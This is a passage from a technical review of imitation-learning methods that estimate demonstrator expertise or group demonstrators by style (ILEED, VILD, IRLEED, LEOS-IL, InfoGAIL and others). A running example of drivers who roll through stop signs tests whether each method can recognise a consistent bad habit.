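| Five at 0.99, five at 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| All ten at 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| Evenly spread from 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

ILEED learned a good policy from ten demonstrators, only one of whom was competent. The other nine moved randomly and had no wrong action in common, so their moves cancelled out and the competent demonstrator supplied the only consistent pattern in the data. If the nine had shared a habit, it would have been a consistent pattern too.

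In the third row of the table, all ten demonstrators were nearly perfect, yet cloning scored only 0.63. Since there were no bad demonstrators to filter out, some of ILEED's advantage in this grid world must come from something other than identifying them. In a different grid world, where the agent has to pass through a gap in a strip of lava, both methods scored 0.95 with every mix of demonstrators.

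For human data, Beliaev and colleagues used the Robomimic recordings of six people steering a robot arm to pick up a square nut and put it on a rod. The people came in pairs graded worse, okay and better, with 50 recordings each. The rival method was cloning with a network that remembers earlier states. These are the success rates of the trained policies, in per cent:

| Training data | Cloning with memory | ILEED |
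|---|---|---|
| Worse pair | 39.3 | 46.7 |
| Okay pair | 45.3 | 53.3 |
| Better pair | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Worse and okay | 55.3 | 59.3 |
| Worse and better | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| Okay and better | 74.0 | 77.3 |
| All six people | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| Average | 61.6 | 66.4 |

ILEED gained about seven or eight points when both people had the same grade, three or four when the data mixed two grades, and nothing on the full dataset. If the gains came from telling good demonstrators from bad ones, they should have been largest where the two were mixed. Each figure is an average of only three training runs, so the pattern may be partly luck, but it does not suggest that ILEED was mainly filtering out weak demonstrators. The full dataset also gave ILEED its best result, so adding the worse pair's recordings did no harm.

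The chess experiment tested the expertise estimates themselves. Beliaev and colleagues took endgames with only kings and pawns from a public collection of about ten million games and divided them into five groups by the players' ratings. The estimated expertise, from the weakest group to the strongest, was 0.9207, 0.9274, 0.9298, 0.9328 and 0.9329. Chance would put five groups in the right order once in 120 times, so the estimates do reflect skill. But the top two are almost identical, and each estimate is for a whole group. Estimating a single player's expertise from a few games would be much harder.

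In these three experiments, Beliaev and colleagues gave each demonstrator a single expertise number, after finding that letting expertise vary from state to state did not improve the results. Varying it did help in a final simulation, which chained three grid worlds where the agent had to unlock a door, pass the lava and cross an empty room. Each of three demonstrators was expert in one world and acted almost entirely at random in the other two. ILEED scored 0.70, against 0.44 for the best demonstrator and 0.10 for cloning. With a single expertise number per demonstrator it scored 0.19, and without the demonstrators' identities it scored 0.10. ILEED could therefore combine different demonstrators' skills across successive tasks, though the learned policy still often failed to unlock the door.

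This last experiment is the closest to the problem of a capable driver who makes mistakes only at stop signs. It is the paper's only experiment of this kind, and its demonstrators failed by acting at random.

### Inferring the intended action

Tangkaratt and colleagues had earlier built a noise model for continuous actions, which they called VILD. In each state, the demonstrator intends to take a good action $a_t$ but carries out

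$$u_t = a_t + \varepsilon_t,\qquad \varepsilon_t\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\,C_i),$$

where $\mathcal{N}(0,C_i)$ is a bell curve centred on zero and $C_i$ describes its spread for demonstrator $i$. A small spread means high expertise. To limit compounding error, VILD doesn't copy actions. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would make people's behaviour sensible and then trains a policy by trial and error to earn that reward. For each recorded action, the program estimates what the person intended. If the person seems expert, it stays close to what they did. Otherwise it leans towards whatever the current reward favours.

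With ten simulated demonstrators for a running robot, VILD scored 4,559, while the best method that ignored differences in demonstrator quality scored 1,244. VILD had no clear advantage on a simulated humanoid. It ranked the demonstrators accurately by expertise, but its estimates of the spread of their noise were less exact for the worst ones. A supervised method with the same noise model but no inferred reward did much worse than VILD, which supports the argument about compounding error.

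The published version, *Variational Imitation Learning with Diverse-quality Demonstrations* (Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues, 2020), adds two tests in which the noise did not follow the assumed bell curve. In a simulated moon landing, the demonstrators' errors came from altering the good policy's parameters, and VILD still learned to land and ranked the demonstrators fairly well. It also outperformed most of the other methods tested on about 5,000 actions from crowdsourced recordings of people steering a robot arm. However, the robot-arm test required five million steps of trial and error, which imitation learning is often meant to avoid.

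### The stop sign under the noise model

Eighty of the hundred drivers in the running example roll through 2% of stop signs, and twenty roll through 60%. Suppose that stopping and rolling through are the only two actions, and that ILEED estimates expertise at stop signs separately from expertise elsewhere. If stopping is the good action, even a driver with zero expertise in the model rolls through only half the time. ILEED therefore assigns the twenty habitual drivers zero expertise and predicts a rate of 50%. Over 200 stop signs, it predicts about 100 rolling stops for each of them, with a standard deviation of about 7, but each actually made about 120.

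That is a poor fit, and it gets worse as the habit gets stronger, because the prediction stays at 50% even for a driver who never stops. The program still correctly identifies whom to copy. It gives no weight to the twenty drivers' behaviour at stop signs, and the policy it learns rolls through at most 2% of the signs, compared with 13.6% for the clone.

The good result depends on the number of actions. Suppose the drivers behave as before, but the designer's list of actions now has ten levels of braking at the sign, of which the drivers use only two, one for stopping and one for rolling. A uniform choice now gives rolling a chance of 10% and spreads another 80% over levels that nobody used, so low expertise explains the habitual drivers badly. The best achievable loss per stop is 0.46 if the policy copies the careful drivers and 0.40 if it averages everyone, as a clone does. With two actions,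 the figures were 0.22 and 0.40. The best fit is now the clone itself, with full expertise for all hundred drivers and a rolling-stop rate of 13.6%.

Whether expertise can vary by state also matters. Suppose every state offers two actions, stop signs make up one decision in a hundred, and all the drivers act well 98% of the time everywhere else. With a single number per person, both groups of drivers have an estimated expertise of about 0.96 or higher, and the policy still rolls through at least 12% of stop signs. To do better, the program would have to learn an embedding that distinguishes stop signs from other states.

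The same embedding affects how the program rates the habitual drivers on the industrial road, where only they supplied recordings. If it represents stop signs there like stop signs elsewhere, the drivers' low expertise carries over and the policy can ignore their example, which is an advantage over cloning. But if the embedding separates the industrial road from other places, no recordings contradict theirs, and the program can rate them as experts. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) describes ILEED as assuming that consistent actions are of high quality and variable ones of low quality. Habitual actions are consistent, so this assumption favours them wherever no other driver's recordings contradict them.

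Continuous actions raise a similar difficulty. Suppose the good policy keeps 30 metres from the car ahead, with a standard deviation of 2 metres, and one driver always keeps 10. Neither ILEED nor VILD can move the centre of that driver's curve. They can only widen it, to a standard deviation of about 20 metres, which makes a gap of 50 metres as likely as a gap of 10. In ILEED this corresponds to an expertise of 0.01. A steady tailgater and a driver whose distance varies widely would get the same score. If the good policy may have several curves, the program could instead keep the 10-metre gap as one of them and count the tailgater as an expert.

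Evidence from people suggests that such consistency is common. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a commuter with three routes to work who has taken the same longer route four days in a row. A standard noise model, in which better actions are more likely and every choice is independent, still predicts the shortest route on the fifth day. They tested such a model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, and it predicted the players' next moves no better than guessing in any of the three kitchens. Their own model assumes a person has a fixed, possibly flawed policy and updates its estimate of that policy as the person acts. It predicted the moves nearly as well as a clone trained on many other people's games.

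Unlike the model that failed in Overcooked, ILEED learns something from a driver's past. After many rolling stops, it rates the driver as unreliable at stop signs, but it cannot predict that the driver will probably roll through the next one.

Mistaking a bias for noise also makes it harder to infer what people want. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that treating simulated people's consistent bias as noise led to much worse estimates of their reward, including in a driving task. Assuming the right kind of bias often recovered much of the lost accuracy, even when the assumed strength was wrong. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that fitting each person's noise level helps but can't always capture systematically biased behaviour.

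Beliaev and colleagues call their model of people's faults simple, because it has one number per state, and they leave faults other than noisy actions to future work. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) list ILEED among the methods that cannot handle structured faults. They report that it scored well below their method, which models a demonstrator as a mixture of two policies.

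### Adding a personal bias

Two of ILEED's five authors returned to the problem in work first posted in 2024. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, give each demonstrator two kinds of fault. Their method, IRLEED, assumes a shared reward $r$, to which demonstrator $i$ adds a personal bias $\epsilon_i$. The person then acts according to

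$$\pi_i(a\mid s)\propto\exp\big(\beta_i\,Q_{r+\epsilon_i}(s,a)\big),$$

where $Q_{r+\epsilon_i}(s,a)$ is the long-run value of action $a$ under the biased reward. The precision $\beta_i$ says how reliably the person picks the actions that they value most. A clumsy driver has low precision. A driver who rolls through stop signs to save time can have high precision and a bias in favour of speed. Beliaev and Pedarsani present ILEED as the special case with no bias and no account of how actions lead to later states.

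This removes the 50% ceiling. If we ignore later consequences and set everyone's precision to 1, a driver's log-odds of rolling through equal the difference in value between rolling and stopping. That difference is −3.89 for the careful drivers and +0.41 for the habitual ones, so adding a bias of 4.3 towards rolling to the careful drivers' values predicts the habitual drivers' 60% exactly.

Beliaev and Pedarsani compared the methods on simulated demonstrators with distorted values. In the most relevant setting, the distortions were strong and the demonstrators were perfectly precise, so each made the same mistakes every time. In the moon-landing task, ILEED's policy reached 85% of the best demonstrator's score and IRLEED's reached 114%, with neither allowed to practise. Both reached 105% in a simpler task, balancing a pole on a cart. The distortions were drawn at random for each of the three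 demonstrators, so the test did not include a habit that several people share.

The new freedom creates a new ambiguity. The program observes only the sum of the shared reward and the personal bias, so it can move any amount from one to the other without changing its predictions. At the extreme, the shared reward could be zero and every driver's behaviour could be entirely personal. To prevent this, Beliaev and Pedarsani penalise large biases. In the stop-sign example, a light penalty on the squares of the biases sets the shared value at the average over all drivers:

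0.8 × (−3.89) + 0.2 × 0.41 = −3.03.

A policy based on that value would roll through 4.6% of stop signs, a third of the clone's rate but more than twice a careful driver's. Even when IRLEED describes the habit correctly, part of it can still end up in the shared reward, because the penalty is smaller when all hundred drivers have a small bias than when twenty of them account for the whole difference. Beliaev and Pedarsani offer no guarantee that the reward they recover is closer to the true one than the reward ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would find.

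## Treating a demonstrator as a mixture of two policies

Unlike Beliaev and Pedarsani, who give every demonstrator a personal bias, Pan and colleagues assume that all demonstrators share one good policy and one bad policy, and differ only in how often they follow each. Their method is LEOS-IL (Latent Expertise and Optimality Scoring based Imitation Learning). The bad policy can be as consistent as the good one, so the model can represent a bad habit that many people share.

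### One number per person

LEOS-IL treats the state–action pairs recorded from demonstrator $i$ as draws from

$$\rho_i(s,a)=\alpha_i\,\rho_{\text{good}}(s,a)+(1-\alpha_i)\,\rho_{\text{bad}}(s,a).$$

Here $\rho_{\text{good}}(s,a)$ is how often a state-action pair occurs when someone follows the good policy throughout, and $\rho_{\text{bad}}(s,a)$ is the same for the bad policy. Each demonstrator has a single expertise value $\alpha_i$, the probability that a randomly chosen pair of theirs came from the good policy. The optimality score varies from pair to pair and is the probability that a particular pair came from the good policy.

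The formula covers states as well as actions, so being close to a junction at high speed can count as evidence of bad driving whatever the driver does next. It describes the pooled data better than it describes any one person's driving, because a person who switched policies halfway through a drive would reach states that neither policy reaches alone.

Suppose that at the stop sign the good policy always stops and the bad one always rolls through. An expertise of 0.98 for the eighty careful drivers and 0.40 for the twenty who habitually roll through then predicts their roll-through rates of 2% and 60% exactly, without ILEED's ceiling of 50%. But as with ILEED, less consistent policies fit equally well. Here, the good policy could roll through 2% of the time and the bad one 60%, with an expertise of 1 for the careful drivers and 0 for the others.

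Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, studied the same ambiguity in data with wrong labels. They prove that, once we know which class is which, the solution is unique if neither class is a blend of the other class and something else. This solution also makes the two classes as different as possible. Here, one policy would always stop and the other would always roll, which is convenient because the policy to imitate would be better than any of the careful drivers. Pan and colleagues similarly assume that the recordings include anchor points, meaning some pairs that almost certainly came from the good policy and some that almost certainly came from the bad one.

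### Guessing who acted

LEOS-IL has only the demonstrators' identities to learn from, so it trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced a given state-action pair. A pair typical of demonstrators with high expertise is probably good. The idea comes from *Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets via Surrogate Set Classification* (Lu, Lei and colleagues, 2021), which trains a classifier by having it predict which of several unlabelled datasets an example came from.

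A formula connects the guess to the score. Let $x$ be the optimality score of a pair, calculated as if half of all pairs were good, and let $\mu_i$ be demonstrator $i$'s share of the data. Bayes' rule gives

$$\Pr(i\mid s,a)=\frac{\mu_i\,[\alpha_i x+(1-\alpha_i)(1-x)]}{\sum_j \mu_j\,[\alpha_j x+(1-\alpha_j)(1-x)]}.$$

If two drivers supplied equal amounts of data and have expertise of 0.9 and 0.1, the probability that a pair with score $x$ came from the better driver is $0.1+0.8x$. The score is 1 if the classifier estimates this probability at 90%, 0.75 if it estimates 70%, and 0.5 if it estimates 50%, meaning it does not separate the drivers.

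Lu and colleagues build this conversion into the neural network as a fixed last layer. The network produces $x$, the layer turns it into a probability for each source, and training adjusts the network until those probabilities fit the recorded sources. They prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, this recovers the right scores if the shares of good examples are known and at least two of them differ. They took the shares from outside the training data, as when medical reports give the disease rate in each region. They note that the shares cannot be estimated from unlabelled data without further assumptions.

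LEOS-IL has no such outside source, so it estimates the shares and the scores in turn:

1. Give each demonstrator a random expertise between 0.1 and 0.9.
2. Train the network to predict the demonstrators, holding the expertise values fixed.
3. Label a pair good if its score exceeds 0.5, and set each person's expertise to the fraction of their pairs that are now labelled good.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds.
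5. If the variance of the expertise values is below 0.0005, start again from new random values.

This resembles EM, except that each pair counts as wholly good or wholly bad. The network therefore trains on its own mistakes, and Pan and colleagues warn that these errors can reinforce each other. Sometimes all the demonstrators end up with nearly the same expertise. The bracket in the formula is then the same for each of them and cancels, so knowing who acted gives no information about $x$. The restart rule is meant to catch this.

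The starting values are a weakness. Wu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision*, found that methods of this family perform poorly with randomly chosen shares. But Lu and colleagues found that shifting each true share by up to 0.2 made the classifier only slightly worse. LEOS-IL therefore has to get from random shares to shares close to the true ones with no outside check, and Lu and colleagues' proof does not cover this step.

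### When good and bad come back swapped

Replacing every $\alpha_i$ with $1-\alpha_i$ and every $x$ with $1-x$ leaves the formula's probabilities unchanged. The program can therefore swap the labels of the good and bad policies, depending on its random start. Crowdsourcing researchers often settle which is which by assuming that the average contributor does better than chance, but Pan and colleagues cannot assume this because they designed LEOS-IL for data in which most of the behaviour may be bad.

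Instead, an expert checks the labels of a few state–action pairs, and if most of them are wrong, the program reverses all the labels and expertise values. A few checks can be enough because the program has already sorted the pairs into two groups using unlabelled data. The survey *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) describes a 1995 proof by Castelli and Cover that once the two parts of a mixture are known, labels are needed only to determine which part is which, and the error falls exponentially with the number of labels.

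Pan and colleagues used five queries in their main tests. On one simulated robot they also tried a single query, which they judged to work about as well. On data of widely varying quality, the final policy scored 5,434 with one query and 6,085 with five. On mostly bad data, it scored 5,810 with one and 5,932 with five. The risk of using one query depends on the accuracy of the labels. At 99.9% accuracy, a randomly chosen pair will almost never give the wrong answer. At 90%, which the first stage achieved on the mostly bad data in the main test, a single answer would cause a wrong reversal one time in ten, while a majority of five would do so less than one time in a hundred. With only five training runs per setting, the experiment could easily have missed a failure that happens one time in ten.

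Wu and colleagues' method requires only knowing which of two datasets has the higher share of positive examples. For demonstrators, the equivalent would be knowing which of two drivers is safer, so an expert may not need to judge actions at all.

### Refining the scores through practice

The second stage trains a policy by trial and error in a simulator. The reward for a pair with score $x$ is $-\ln(1-x)$, which is 0.7 at a score of 0.5 and 4.6 at 0.99. The scoring network has so far been trained only on the demonstrators' data, so its scores may be wrong in states that the new policy reaches. LEOS-IL therefore keeps training the network, with a penalty for giving high scores to the new policy's behaviour, which is poor at first. It also repeatedly reselects the highest-scoring fraction $k$ of the demonstrators' pairs as its good examples.

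As the policy improves, the penalty begins to apply to good behaviour. LEOS-IL therefore freezes the set of good examples once the set has almost stopped changing. When Pan and colleagues removed that rule, the final score on one robot fell from 6,085 to 2,130.

Even perfect scores don't guarantee a good policy. A car could collect reward indefinitely by stopping at a sign and never leaving, if only the good policy ever stands still there. Pan and colleagues claimed to guarantee policy recovery and convergence in an earlier ICML abstract. In the later version, they prove recovery only under a condition that rules out such shortcuts, and they don't show that the condition holds in any of the tests.

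### Six simulated demonstrators

The tests used four simulated robots that learn to run, walk or swim. For each robot, Pan and colleagues trained a policy on the true reward, saving a checkpoint from early in training as the bad policy and one from the end as the good policy. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the bad policy scored 1,266 and the good one 6,766. Six artificial demonstrators supplied 5,000 pairs each, mixed from the two checkpoints in different proportions. In the general test, expertise ran in equal steps from 0.1 to 0.9. In the low-expertise test, it ran from 0.05 to 0.15, so only a tenth of all pairs were good.

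In the general test the first stage labelled at least 99.9% of pairs correctly on every robot and estimated each person's expertise to within a fraction of a percentage point. The low-expertise test was much harder. The table gives precision, the percentage of pairs labelled good that really were good:

| Robot | First stage, general | First stage, low expertise | After refinement, low expertise |
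|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 99.9 | 51.8 | 98.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 100.0 | 73.7 | 99.9 |
| Swimmer | 100.0 | 78.8 | 87.9 |
| Walker2d | 99.9 | 43.0 | 92.4 |

On Ant, the first stage found nearly all of the 3,000 good pairs but also labelled about 2,900 of the 27,000 bad pairs as good. This may be because the classifier has to detect differences of about one percentage point to tell a certainly bad pair from one that is equally likely to be good or bad. Under the conversion formula, when expertise runs from 0.05 to 0.15, a certainly bad pair has a 15.7% to 17.6% probability of coming from any given demonstrator, while an equally uncertain pair has a 16.7% probability for every demonstrator. The program also needed three to ten random starts on average to pass the restart rule, whereas one had always been enough in the general test.

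In the low-expertise test, the first stage overestimated every demonstrator's expertise, by about 0.1 on Ant, but its average estimates ranked the six demonstrators correctly on every robot. The ranking may matter more than the exact estimates when deciding whom to leave out.

The improvement from refinement is less impressive than it looks, because Pan and colleagues set $k$ to the true share of good pairs (50% in one test and 10% in the other), which someone with real recordings would not know. For Ant in the low-expertise test, the first stage's own estimates average 20%. With $k$ at 20%, even a perfect ranking would have a precision of only 50%, and the policy scored 1,757 instead of 5,932, not far above the bad checkpoint. Setting $k$ too low did little harm, with a score of 5,888 at 5%, so a low guess would be safer.

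These are the scores of the final policies. GAIL, short for generative adversarial imitation learning, also practises in the simulator, but it treats all the demonstrations as good:

| Robot and test | Cloning | ILEED | GAIL | LEOS-IL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, general | 1,342 | 1,428 | 1,387 | 6,085 |
| HalfCheetah, general | 2,318 | 1,526 | 3,036 | 8,751 |
| Swimmer, general | 21 | 17 | 77 | 305 |
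| Walker2d, general | 308 | 440 | 949 | 3,959 |
| Ant, low expertise | 1,473 | 1,377 | 1,440 | 5,932 |
| HalfCheetah, low expertise | 3,754 | 3,768 | 3,163 | 7,335 |
| Swimmer, low expertise | 28 | 34 | 37 | 195 |
| Walker2d, low expertise | 437 | 605 | 738 | 2,962 |

Beliaev and colleagues reported that ILEED beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings. Here it was hardly better than plain cloning, as one would expect if modelling demonstrators' faults as random noise doesn't work when a bad policy acts consistently.

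The comparison with LEOS-IL is not quite fair to cloning or ILEED, though, since LEOS-IL had three million steps of practice and they had none. Their scores also depended heavily on when training stopped. On Swimmer in the general test, the best policy that cloning produced at any point scored 329 and ILEED's best scored 345, both above LEOS-IL's 305. Nobody could pick out those policies without knowing the true reward, but the low final scores do partly reflect unstable training. GAIL is the better comparison because it also had practice, and LEOS-IL scored between two and five times as high as GAIL.

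### From simulated robots to unsafe habits

Pan and colleagues tested only artificial demonstrators, not humans. These demonstrators followed the model's formula exactly and differed only in how much good behaviour they contributed. The classifier could tell them apart only by quality, so the split it found had to be the right one.

People differ in many other ways. *Learning to Discern* (2023) notes that equally successful demonstrations can be quite different, which makes quality harder to judge. *Better Than Diverse Demonstrators* (Xue, Chen and Gombolay, 2025) treats differences of strategy and imperfect actions as separate problems that occur together. In an electric car, for instance, some drivers slow down by lifting off the accelerator and others by pressing the brake. This difference shows up every time they slow down, whereas rolling stops show up only at stop signs, so a program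 looking for the two policies that best explain who was driving would probably find the two ways of slowing down.

The expert's answers would not fix this. Both ways of slowing down are fine, so the expert would approve nearly every pair, and whether the labels were reversed would depend on which pairs came up. The program would still present one group of drivers as the experts. Dan, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning*, give a guarantee for naming the parts of a mixture by majority vote. The number of labels required grows with the inverse square of the gap between the correct class's share of a part and the next largest share. If the split has nothing to do with safety, safe behaviour is equally common on both sides, so no number of answers can show that one side is safer.

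Assuming a single bad policy can do more harm. Suppose three drivers supply equal amounts of data. Ines drives well, Jonas tailgates, and Kim drives well except that she never stops at stop signs, which make up a hundredth of the recordings. Half of Jonas's pairs show too short a gap, compared with 5% of the other drivers' pairs. If the program treats short gaps as the mark of the bad policy, it will estimate expertise at about 0.95 for Ines and Kim and about 0.5 for Jonas. Every rolling stop comes from Kim, whose estimated expertise is high, so the best-fitting score for rolling stops is 1. Full stops come equally from Ines and Jonas, and their best-fitting score is 0.22. The program would therefore label rolling through good and stopping bad. Reversing all the labels would correct this, but it would also label tailgating good.

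A model with more policies could separate the two habits. *A Mutual Contamination Analysis of Mixed Membership and Partial Label Models* (Katz-Samuels and Scott, 2016) shows that data from several sources can reveal more than two shared components, though not which is which. There must be at least as many sources as components, the sources must mix the components in sufficiently varied proportions, and the components must be sufficiently distinct. In principle, data from a hundred drivers could therefore reveal a good policy and several bad habits, but somebody would have to decide how many policies to look for and then label each one.

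Unsafe habits may also leave too few clear examples. The near-perfect accuracy in the general test implies that the two checkpoints' pairs hardly overlapped, as one might expect when one robot runs well and the other has barely learned to move. A careful driver and one who rolls through stop signs, however, behave identically almost everywhere else. If stop signs make up a hundredth of all decisions and the program labels everything correctly, expertise is 0.9998 for the careful drivers and 0.994 for those who roll through. The variance across all hundred drivers is then about 0.000005, a hundredth of the restart threshold, so LEOS-IL would discard the correct answer as a collapse and start again. Lowering the threshold would keep that answer, but also many of the collapsed solutions the rule is meant to catch.

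## Grouping demonstrators by style

LEOS-IL searches for one good and one bad policy, and it requires a record of which demonstrator produced each trajectory. Other methods group trajectories by style, meaning a consistent way of acting, good or bad. Some of them do so without a record of who was acting, which would suit data such as the passing cars that Sonmez and colleagues trained on. The hope is that one group will contain the demonstrators with the unsafe habit, so that someone can inspect that group and exclude it.

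### Fitting several policies to unnamed trajectories

A mixture of policies assumes that there are $K$ policies and that each trajectory follows one of them from start to finish. If group $j$ supplies a share $\nu_j$ of the trajectories, the probability of the actions in trajectory $i$ is

$$\Pr(\tau_i)=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\nu_j\prod_{t}\pi_j(a_t\mid s_t),$$

where the product runs over the steps of the trajectory. EM can estimate the groups and their policies together, much as it estimates answers and error rates for crowd workers. It starts from random policies. The E-step then computes the probability that trajectory $i$ belongs to group $j$:

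$$u_{ij}=\frac{\nu_j\prod_t\pi_j(a_t\mid s_t)}{\sum_l\nu_l\prod_t\pi_l(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The M-step retrains the policy of each group $j$ on all the trajectories, weighting trajectory $i$ by $u_{ij}$, and sets $\nu_j$ to the average of those weights. The two steps repeat until the groups stop changing.

Versions differ mainly in the refitting step. *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering* (2017) estimates a reward for each group and derives the policy from it. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) fits the policies without estimating rewards first, because earlier methods of this kind relied on a short list of discrete states and could not handle tutoring software logs. *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs* (2022) assigns each trajectory wholly to one group and then estimates how often each next state follows each action.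 Applied to drivers, this would partly group them by vehicle, since a loaded van and a small car respond differently to the same brake pressure.

In the stop-sign example, suppose EM has already found the two policies, which roll through 2% and 60% of signs, and a new drive passes ten signs. The chance that the driver belongs to the habitual group is 15% if the driver rolled through two signs and 93% if the driver rolled through three. Habitual drivers would roll through at least three signs on about 99% of such drives, so one unnamed drive is usually enough to tell which group its driver belongs to.

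Finding the policies requires at least three stop signs per drive, however many drives there are, because there are three unknowns: the two rolling-stop rates and the share of habitual drives. Drives with one sign each give only the overall rate of 13.6%, and drives with two signs give only two numbers, the share with one rolling stop and the share with two.

Grouping people this way can also confuse differences in what they want with differences in how consistently they act. One driver rolls through stop signs because he values the time saved, while another means to stop but brakes erratically. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) points out that many mixture methods assume everybody acts with the same degree of randomness, and so can mistake erratic behaviour for a different goal. Its model gives each trajectory one of several rewards and one of several temperatures, where a higher temperature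 means more random choices. Any reward can occur with any temperature, so a group of people who want the same thing can include both steady and erratic ones.

Doubling the reward and the temperature together leaves behaviour unchanged, so Zhu and colleagues fix the scale of the rewards. They then prove that, in a known environment with a finite number of states and under some further conditions, long enough trajectories determine the rewards, the temperatures, the number of groups and the size of each. Only the labels remain arbitrary, so the proof does not show which reward to copy. When they applied the method to 140 autumn journeys by 79 white storks, the best-scoring model had four rewards and three temperatures. Younger birds tended to be in a group that migrated southwest, and older birds in one that stayed in the north. These groups appear to reflect real differences among the storks,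 but neither group's behaviour is a mistake.

### Turning a style into a list of numbers

A style encoder is a neural network that converts a trajectory, or part of one, into a short code, so that similar behaviour gets similar codes. Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, built an early one on top of GAIL, the method that trains a policy in a simulator until a second network can't tell its behaviour from the demonstrators'. Their version adds a code $c$:

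1. Draw a code at random from a fixed set, such as two equally likely values.
2. Let the policy drive with the code as an extra input.
3. Reward the policy for driving that resembles the human recordings.
4. Train another network, $Q$, to guess the code from the driving, and reward the policy for making the guess easy, by increasing the average of $\log Q(c\mid\tau)$.

The policy benefits from the last step only if it uses its code, so it learns to drive in two recognisable ways, one for each code. Both have to resemble the human data. Afterwards, $Q$ can assign codes to the human recordings.

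Li and colleagues tested InfoGAIL on 80 recorded trajectories from a racing simulator. When the recordings showed overtaking, one value of the code came to mean passing on the left and the other passing on the right, and $Q$ sorted 81.9% of the recorded state–action pairs correctly. The standard clustering algorithm k-means managed 55.4%, barely above chance, and a network trained on the correct labels reached 90.8%. InfoGAIL used neither labels nor drivers' identities in training, but the researchers had picked manoeuvres with two obvious variants and had given the code two values. The code also describes manoeuvres rather than drivers, since the same driver may overtake on either side. The researchers supplied the judgement that crashing is bad by adding a separate reward for every step the car kept going.

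Recent driving systems use style groups to reproduce a range of drivers. Hu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Making the World React Realistically*, simulate traffic for testing self-driving cars. A pretrained encoder assigns each vehicle to one of three style clusters based on its recent motion, and a router then picks one of that cluster's three specialised policies. Training penalises every policy for leaving the road or coming too close to other vehicles. *A Large-Language-Model Supported Personalized Driving Framework for Lane Change in Highway Scenarios* (2026) sorts lane changes into three styles with k-means and then ranks them by intensity within each style. Because the goal is variety, these systems don't need to identify drivers who are unfit to copy.

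### How recognisable a person is

A program can recognise a chess player from their moves alone. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) started with a network that predicts the moves of typical human players and trained a separate copy on the games of each of 400 people. To identify who had played a set of 100 other games, they ran all 400 copies on the set and chose the player whose copy predicted the most moves correctly. They identified the right player 98.3% of the time.

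They then repeated the test using only blunders, which they defined as moves that cut the player's estimated chance of winning by more than 10%. Accuracy rose slightly, to 98.9%. Recurring mistakes are evidently at least as personal as good moves, which is encouraging for finding bad habits. However, the test needed player names to choose each copy's training games and an evaluation of each position to identify blunders. Recordings of driving or office work seldom come with such an evaluation. The personal models also needed a lot of data. They predicted moves better than the general model when trained on 5,000 games per player, but worse when trained on 1,000.

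A single encoder is less demanding. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, trained one on 63.7 million games by 16,181 named players. It converts each game into 512 numbers, and training makes these numbers more similar for games by the same player and less similar for games by different players. To identify someone, the program averages the numbers from 100 anonymous games and finds the candidate whose 100 named reference games match most closely. With 2,844 candidates it was right 98% of the time, including for players whose games weren't used in training. The training and reference games had to be labeled with players' names, but not with the quality of play.

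Much of that accuracy comes from memorised openings. A simple comparison of the first five moves identified the right player 93% of the time. Without the first 15 moves, a similar comparison was right only 24% of the time, while the encoder still reached 86%. Differences in skill do not explain the encoder's accuracy, because it reached 93% among players with nearly equal ratings.

The researchers also split each player's games as White by whether the first move was e4 or d4, the two most common openings. On average, the codes for the two halves were as far apart as those of two different players, so a program that clustered the codes without names could easily mistake one person who plays both openings for two people. An encoder trained on anonymous trajectories has no names to help it separate differences between people from differences between occasions.

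### Checking driving styles against accident records

Xu, Agbozo and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification of Driving Styles from Naturalistic Driving Data*, note that relatively few studies compare their style groups with independent records of what happened on the road. They compared theirs with accident records for 73 vehicles in China. They trained a separate network on about two months of driving from each vehicle to describe its responses relative to a standard speed profile, then clustered the results into four styles. The method needed to know which recordings came from the same vehicle, but it did not use the accident records to form the groups.

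In the four groups, 1 of 11, 5 of 14, 6 of 12 and 19 of 36 vehicles had an insurance claim for an accident in the preceding policy period, a range of 9% to 53%. Differences that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the link between group and accidents is suggestive at best. Its meaning is also unclear, because vehicles in the group with the most accidents averaged 56 km/h, against 5 to 9 km/h in the other three, which could reflect where the vehicles worked as much as how people drove them. The figures do not account for distance driven or who was at fault.

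When Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis without the standard speed profile, the same recordings yielded four different groups, with accident rates between 40% and 46%, close to the overall 42%. Those groups overlapped heavily, so a measure of cluster separation would have favoured the more informative grouping, which used the profile. But such a measure is not a reliable guide in general, because clusters can separate well for reasons unrelated to accidents. *Heterogeneity-aware risk-adaptive trajectory planning for UAVs in air-ground multi-agent interaction* nevertheless treats clean separation as validation of its three driving styles, which were found in about 24 seconds of driving from each of 51 vehicles. If researchers use accident records to choose between groupings, those records have become safety labels.

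A driver's group may change with the traffic. *Analysis of the distraction impact on driving performance across driving styles* divided 40 people in a simulator into aggressive and non-aggressive drivers, separately for each of four traffic conditions. Only 15 stayed in the same group throughout, and the other 25 switched at least once. Assigning groups by coin flip would have kept about five people in the same group, so the grouping does capture something lasting about drivers.

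### A habit that cuts across the groups

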